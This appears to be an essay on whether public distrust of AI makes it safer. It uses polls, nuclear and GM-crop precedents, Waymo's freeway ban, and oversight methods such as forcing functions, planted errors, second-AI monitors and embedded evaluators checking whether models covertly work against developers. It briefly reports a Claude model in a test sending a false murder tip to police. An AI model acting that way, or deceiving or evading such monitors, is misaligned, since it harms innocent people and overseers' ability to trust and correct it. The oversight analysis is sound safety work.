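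Concern about control crosses party lines. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Associated Press reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents could call every goal important, though, so the poll doesn't show how much innovation they would give up for more control.

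It is less clear that voters reward politicians who propose strict laws. Data centres featured prominently in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. But in Labow's figures, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. A party can't gain much from a popular position if voters don't trust it to act.

Politicians seem to think openly opposing AI regulation is risky. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some senators opposed the ban to protect states' powers, so the vote was not simply a response to public worry about AI.

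People who distrust both AI companies and regulators may want AI to slow down without agreeing on who should slow it. The Next Web reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore.

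### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Public opposition stopped nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops in some places and barely affected them in others.

| Case | What happened | What helped or hindered opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Austria | Voters narrowly rejected opening a finished plant in 1978 | The government held a referendum on nuclear power |
| Nuclear power on Long Island, New York | The Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion and closed in 1989 without operating commercially | The county refused to take part in an evacuation plan |
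| Nuclear power in France | The state built dozens of reactors despite large protests | Planning was centralised, and France had little oil or gas of its own |
| GM crops in the European Union | The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and farmers still grow very few | Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and ordinary varieties were available |
| GM animal feed in the European Union | Farmers still import millions of tonnes of soya, much of it GM | Shoppers don't see what an animal ate, and Europe grows too little soya |
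| GM crops in the United States | More than 90% of maize and soya is GM | Farmers choose the seed, and food companies didn't have to label the ingredients until 2022 |

In a 2018 Pew survey, about half of Americans thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. But the public could seldom refuse it, because farmers, who benefited from the crops, decided whether to grow them, and most shoppers could not tell which products contained them.

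Opposition was most effective when a technology needed a specific approval, such as a permit or a place on a supermarket shelf, and had a tolerable substitute. Opponents also found it easier to stop nuclear plants that were already becoming a bad investment. American utilities were cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

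A data centre, like a reactor, needs land, power and usually a permit, but most AI software needs none of these from the people it affects. A customer may not know that a bank's software uses AI, just as a shopper may not know that a chicken was fed GM soya.

Even a successful local ban may not reduce use of the technology. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 but kept importing electricity from France, much of it nuclear. Residents of a town without a data centre can likewise use a chatbot that runs in another state.

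### Where distrust fails to slow AI

Data-centre bans have much less effect than their number suggests. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes a project-by-project audit by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts of data centres in areas with bans, but the firm judged that only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be delayed. It expected 38 gigawatts to open across the country in 2027. Most bans did not cover the project's site, came after the developer had a permit, or would expire before construction was due to start.

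The audit left out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, and it could not include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. The true effect is probably larger than the audit found, but it would have to be several times larger to slow AI noticeably.

In February, the firm Sightline Climate made a gloomier forecast, estimating that 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due that year would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). It blamed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline's data overrepresented large, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be delayed. Even if Sightline was right, many of those projects would have been late without any public opposition.

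AI use has grown while distrust has remained high, since convenience and pressure at work can outweigh worries about AI's effects on society. About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from roughly a third in 2024, according to The Next Web.

Distrust has the least influence inside AI companies. A company doesn't need customers' consent to have a new model write its code, run its experiments or help train the next model. The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police came from one of Anthropic's own tests, which involved no customers. Public opinion can affect such use only through the law, investors or the company's own staff.

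### The argument that delay makes AI safer

One reason to want slower adoption is that people need time to find and fix faults. Suppose a system fails seriously once in every 10,000 uses, and engineers need 60 days after the first failure to find and fix the cause. At 1,000 uses a day, about six more failures will happen during those 60 days, compared with about 600 at 100,000 uses a day.

Slower use also delays the discovery of faults. At 1,000 uses a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would take about ten days to appear, instead of a few hours under heavier use. One that occurs once in a million uses would take nearly three years. Delay therefore helps most when engineers, courts or legislators need time to respond to a known problem, and much less when a problem comes to light only through heavy use.

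Slower adoption can also preserve human skills and alternatives. A hospital can switch off a faulty system immediately if its radiologists still read some scans unaided, but not if it has stopped training radiologists, even when the fault is clear.

Mistakes are easier to reverse while a system is small. If the Australian government had first tried Robodebt's income averaging on 1,000 people and taken their appeals seriously, it would have had to cancel the debts of 1,000 people instead of about 433,000.

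In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem of controlling new technologies. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and decisions that people can correct later at a reasonable cost.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because it is hard to show that a complex system is safe. They argue that this slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt. But they also want governments to help useful AI spread, so they would not welcome every delay.

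The Associated Press reports that leaders of companies developing the most advanced AI have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

All of these are arguments for slower or more reversible adoption, and public distrust is only one way to achieve that. Its main advantage is that it can affect every company at once. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas wary customers and strict laws slow all of them. But distrust in one country does not slow adoption in others, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain from it.

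### Objections to relying on distrust

The systems people distrust most aren't reliably the most dangerous ones. Most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, although at least one company's cars have a well-measured safety record. Yet two-thirds of employees in the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues had used AI output at work without checking it. People seem to worry more about a crash they can picture than about a wrong figure in a report.

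Defenders of caution can reply that the public doesn't have to identify the dangerous systems. General wariness can give regulators the political support to investigate, and they can then restrict particular uses. General caution is also reasonable when nobody yet knows which systems are safe. Neither reply works if regulators lack the expertise to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, because restrictions would then target whatever frightened people most recently.

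Refusing a technology can also do harm when people keep using something worse. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) studied Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident. They estimated that the fossil-fuel power that replaced them caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year through air pollution. Few people noticed these deaths, though a nuclear accident would have been widely reported.

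Whether delay is worthwhile depends on what people lose by waiting. Little is lost by waiting a year for an AI system that writes slightly better advertisements, but people could die during a year's wait for one that finds more cancers. In that case, a small trial might be a better precaution than refusing the system.

Distrust may also lead people to hide their use of AI. In the same 47-country survey, 57% of employees said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work. A manager who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote a report won't know to ask for an extra check. Customers' distrust gives companies a similar reason not to disclose the AI in their products.

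Much of this secrecy probably comes from fear of punishment or embarrassment, so organisations can reduce it without becoming less cautious. A law firm could let its staff use AI openly and still require a lawyer to check every cited case. Disclosure laws might help with products, although companies will resist a label that drives customers away.

The most serious worry is that distrust will fade just as AI systems begin making more important decisions. Meta-analyses found that aversion to algorithms had declined up to about 2023, mainly in judgments of competence, and professional chess and Go players now largely accept machine evaluations. A system that fails rarely but catastrophically could run for years without giving people a reason to stay wary, so the safety margin that distrust provides would shrink even if the system had become no safer.

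The surveys since 2022 suggest that general distrust may last longer than this objection assumes. But people can hand AI more decisions even while distrusting it, which would still shrink the safety margin. A better reply is that societies can use a temporary delay to build permanent protections, like the interlocks and safety codes that lifts had by the time passengers stopped worrying.

### What caution cost and bought with driverless cars

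Robotaxis are a good test because safety figures exist for both the machines and human drivers. Waymo, which runs the largest US service, compares its cars with human drivers in the areas where it operates. The table shows its published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
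|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 841 (82% fewer) |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 357 (82% fewer) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 55 (95% fewer) |

Waymo chose the method, which raises the human injury crash rate to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have been in 74% fewer.

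*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, also found a large benefit. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

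If these results are right, delaying robotaxis leads to a measurable number of additional injury crashes. Waymo's total mileage grew from about 220 million miles at the end of March (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, 2026) to 271 million at the end of June, or about 4 million miles a week. At 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, that is about 12 fewer a week. If public distrust had kept the service at half its size, there would have been about six more injury crashes a week. The real number would be somewhat lower, since some robotaxi rides replace bus journeys or trips that nobody would otherwise have made.

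These figures don't show that the cars are safe on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. California's dispute with Waymo is about freeways.

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo's recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). After making changes, the company began gradually resuming freeway trips in late July.

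On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market, although California's order applied only within the state (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

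The ban's clearest drawback is that some trips may now take twice as long, since *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reported that using freeways had cut some ride times by as much as 50%. The ban's effect on safety is unknown. Some passengers will drive themselves on freeways instead, but there is no freeway benchmark for estimating how many crashes Waymo would have prevented there.

The ban's benefit is also partly unknown, because nobody can count the roadworkers a car would have hit. But it did prevent a known fault from spreading. Waymo planned to expand to more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, according to eWeek, and a software fault can affect every car in a fleet at once. The ban also requires Waymo to show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

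The earlier pause shows that delay does not necessarily fix a problem. Waymo stopped freeway rides for about two months, changed its system and resumed, but its cars still drove into work zones. The pause gave engineers time, but apparently nobody outside the company had to confirm that the repair worked before passengers returned.

It is hard to say how much public distrust contributed to the ban. California officials had specific incidents to respond to and might have acted even if robotaxis had been popular. But footage of the car and the highway patrol circulated widely before the order became public, and Waymo said it took public feedback seriously. Concern for its reputation may help explain why the company also stopped freeway rides in states that had not asked it to.

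Waymo's surface-street service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. The restriction therefore covered the setting where the cars had a known fault, but not the one where the evidence for their safety was good. California's 2026 rules allow even narrower measures. Emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026).

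Demanding near-perfection would have done much more harm. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. If that means at least ten times safer, Waymo's cars meet the standard for serious crashes, with about 19 times fewer than human drivers, but not for all injury crashes, with between five and six times fewer. A regulator who applied the standard to all injury crashes would have blocked a service that was already preventing hundreds of them.

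Reimer also cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the miles behind its figures come from versions no longer on the road.

### When distrust would add safety

Public distrust can slow the spread of AI, but the delay makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety concluded that the federal system for collecting crash data was too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Companies have to report crashes but not how many miles their cars drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Even if public reluctance delayed the expansion for years, regulators would learn little about the other companies' cars unless those companies had to report mileage too.

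The delay also has to do less harm than the failures it prevents. This is most likely where failures would be severe, hard to notice or impossible to undo, and where people already have a reasonable alternative. An AI system that would take over a power grid from experienced operators meets these conditions, but a menu translator doesn't, nor does a well-tested medical system in a town with no doctor.

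Caution about an AI system needs to ease with good evidence of its safety and tighten when a fault appears. Waymo, for example, can regain its freeway permit by meeting a stated requirement. Someone who dislikes AI in general sets no requirement that a particular system could meet, so their distrust gives the system's developer no reason to make it safer.

To improve safety, caution must also apply to the systems that pose the danger. If the greatest risks come from models that laboratories use internally, keeping chatbots out of schools or data centres out of a county will do little to reduce those risks. Public distrust could make these models safer if it led to laws that gave outside inspectors access to each model before a laboratory relied on it, and the power to stop the laboratory from using it.

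## Ways to keep people willing and able to question AI

Disliking AI in general doesn't help a reviewer find a wrong figure in a report. Researchers and companies have tried more direct measures, some aimed at the people who check an AI system's output and others at the company that builds the system.

### Why warnings and explanations disappoint

Warning people that AI makes mistakes is the easiest measure, but a general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and people can believe it without acting on it. Participants in the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed a chatbot even when they doubted it. Training may not be enough either, since wrong advice has misled even physicians who had studied AI literacy.

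Explanations made people no better at rejecting wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, although they seem more promising because they deal with the particular answer. An AI can also explain a wrong answer convincingly, as Jones and colleagues' chatbot did.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A lawyer can easily check the claims of an AI legal assistant that links each one to a sentence in the contract. If the assistant instead writes three paragraphs on why the contract is safe, the lawyer still has to read the whole contract to check them.

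### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test with AI. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

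The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing functions made no significant difference to the share of correct choices. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the averages imply that when it was right, forcing functions reduced correct choices from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

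Participants also found the systems with forcing functions more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others when they had to choose both the ingredient to replace and the best substitute. Both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient to replace.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also reports that there is no known test of whether forcing functions protect people from a manipulative chatbot over a long conversation. A 30-second delay, for example, may offer little protection if the chatbot then spends ten minutes arguing for its answer.

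Unlike the other forcing functions, this one leaves a record, because the reviewer writes down a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. An employer can compare the reviewer's first answers with the final ones to see whether the advice is correcting mistakes or creating them. If the first answers get worse over a year, the reviewer may be losing skill.

The evidence that this method improves decisions is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own, but in their own experiment the method did not differ significantly from the other two forcing functions. It also takes time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help. Busy reviewers may enter a careless guess to reveal the AI's answer, while others may become attached to their first answer and reject a good correction.

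### Showing the system's uncertainty

A system that reports its confidence can direct reviewers to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and marks 100 answers as uncertain, including 30 of the errors. A reviewer who carefully checks only those 100 can catch up to 60% of the errors with a tenth of the work of checking every answer.

People don't always use information about an AI's confidence well. One group in the meal experiment saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but did no better than people who saw only the explanation. The radiologists Agarwal's team studied overrode confident predictions that were usually right.

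Displaying the system's confidence in each answer takes little work, but the developer has to test whether the figures are accurate and repeat the test when the system or its users change. The method also encourages reviewers to overlook errors in answers given with high confidence. In the example above, nobody checks 900 of the answers, and 20 of those are wrong.

### Planting known errors

Airport security screeners look at thousands of X-ray images of bags that contain no weapon. To keep screeners alert, software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to an image, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Managers can see how many of these fake threats each screener catches.

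An organisation can test the people who review its AI's output by adding decisions with known errors. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 decisions a week, of which ten are wrong, and a manager adds 40 with known errors. Errors are now almost five times as common, which should help the reviewer catch them, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the reviewer catches 28 of the 40, the manager can estimate a catch rate of 70%, although with only 40 added errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 82%.

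In Anthropic's experiment with software testers, such a test revealed how rarely the testers refused dangerous commands, which approval rates alone could not have shown. But the company tested each person only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether planting errors regularly would have kept them alert.

Planted errors take up reviewers' time and may lead them to reject correct outputs more often. They can also cause harm if the organisation doesn't remove them before anyone acts on them. The method fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, or if these are easier to spot than real ones. For example, a reviewer who catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss a plausible but illegal reason for refusing a loan.

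### Regular practice without the tool

Practice can preserve the skills a reviewer needs to check a machine or take over from it. Chess and Go professionals get this practice in tournaments, but most employers would have to arrange it.

The harm from practicing without AI depends on how much the tool helps. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial (6.4 cancers per 1,000 people with AI support and 5.0 without it), a clinic that read one in ten scans without AI for practice would find 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 people screened than one that used AI on every scan. The clinic could avoid most of that loss by having radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's.

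It is unclear how much practice people need. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether a few months of using AI harms doctors' skills. The kind of practice also matters, since the airline pilots tested in a simulator had more trouble recognising instrument failures than flying by hand. An hour of routine work without the tool would do little for a reviewer whose job is to notice unusual failures.

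### Using a second AI as a check

A second AI doesn't get bored, and it can check far more output than a person can. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated checker stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did.

Adding another checker helps less if both make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 11% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, both will miss about 12 in every 1,000. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both will miss about 61. Someone who multiplied the two error rates would think the system was five times safer than it is.

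An AI checker may make the same errors as the AI it checks. The attack that beat KataGo, for example, also worked on other Go programs. An organisation can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by choosing a checker from another developer, giving it the original documents instead of the first AI's summary, and testing both systems on the same planted errors.

Running a second system costs money, and someone still has to resolve its false alarms. If it raises too many, people may also start approving the flagged cases without thinking.

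### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators can look for problems that no user could detect. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model isn't enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't assess by testing a model.

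Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give details of individual agreements, and the latter quotes the terms for Apollo.

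| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
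| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in a large training run | OpenAI's general terms on redactions and delays |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | Training runs | OpenAI's general terms. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings |

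These terms give evaluators more freedom than some earlier ones. In June 2026, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo and Transluce can now say publicly whether restrictions affected their conclusions.

The first major report from Anthropic shows how much redactions can still hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the set categories EconoTimes reported.

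A committee of British MPs asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the omitted material could help other AI developers move faster. White acknowledged that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Sharing the report confidentially would let someone other than Anthropic and METR examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

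Embedded evaluators can still disagree with their hosts in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangement has drawn stronger criticism over access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen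 the relationships.

Transluce's restriction on internal models is especially important because Apollo bases its case for embedded evaluation partly on the risks of using models internally. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them, but the public won't.

Evaluators also may not have the power to stop anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the October announcement that METR had too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

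### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The measures differ in how much they depend on the reviewer's own ability at the task.

| Measure | What it can still do when the AI is better |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgment first | Track the reviewer's skill, though most disagreements will be the reviewer's mistakes |
| Forcing functions | Help with errors the reviewer can recognise after more thought |
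| Showing uncertainty | Direct effort to doubtful answers, if the confidence figures are accurate |
| Planted errors | Measure alertness to the kinds of error someone knows how to plant |
| Practice without the tool | Keep a human fallback, probably a less accurate one |
| A second AI | Find errors beyond the reviewer's ability, if it doesn't share them |
| Outside evaluators | Examine training, monitoring and incidents without having to outperform the model |

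Checks by a second AI or outside evaluators depend least on the reviewer, but someone still has to judge whether they work. Planted errors can help test these checks too, because a person can insert a mistake into a correct answer that they couldn't have produced themselves.

Reviewers may also do more good by checking fewer outputs more thoroughly. In the 50 hours it takes to spend three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs, a reviewer could spend an hour on each of 50 chosen at random. With an hour, the original documents and an expert to consult, a reviewer may be able to verify an answer they could not have produced.

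If the system is wrong 1% of the time, 50 checks a week will find one error every two weeks on average, so they will correct very few individual decisions. But if a faulty update raises the error rate to 30%, they should find about 15 errors in the first week, giving the organisation good reason to switch the system off.
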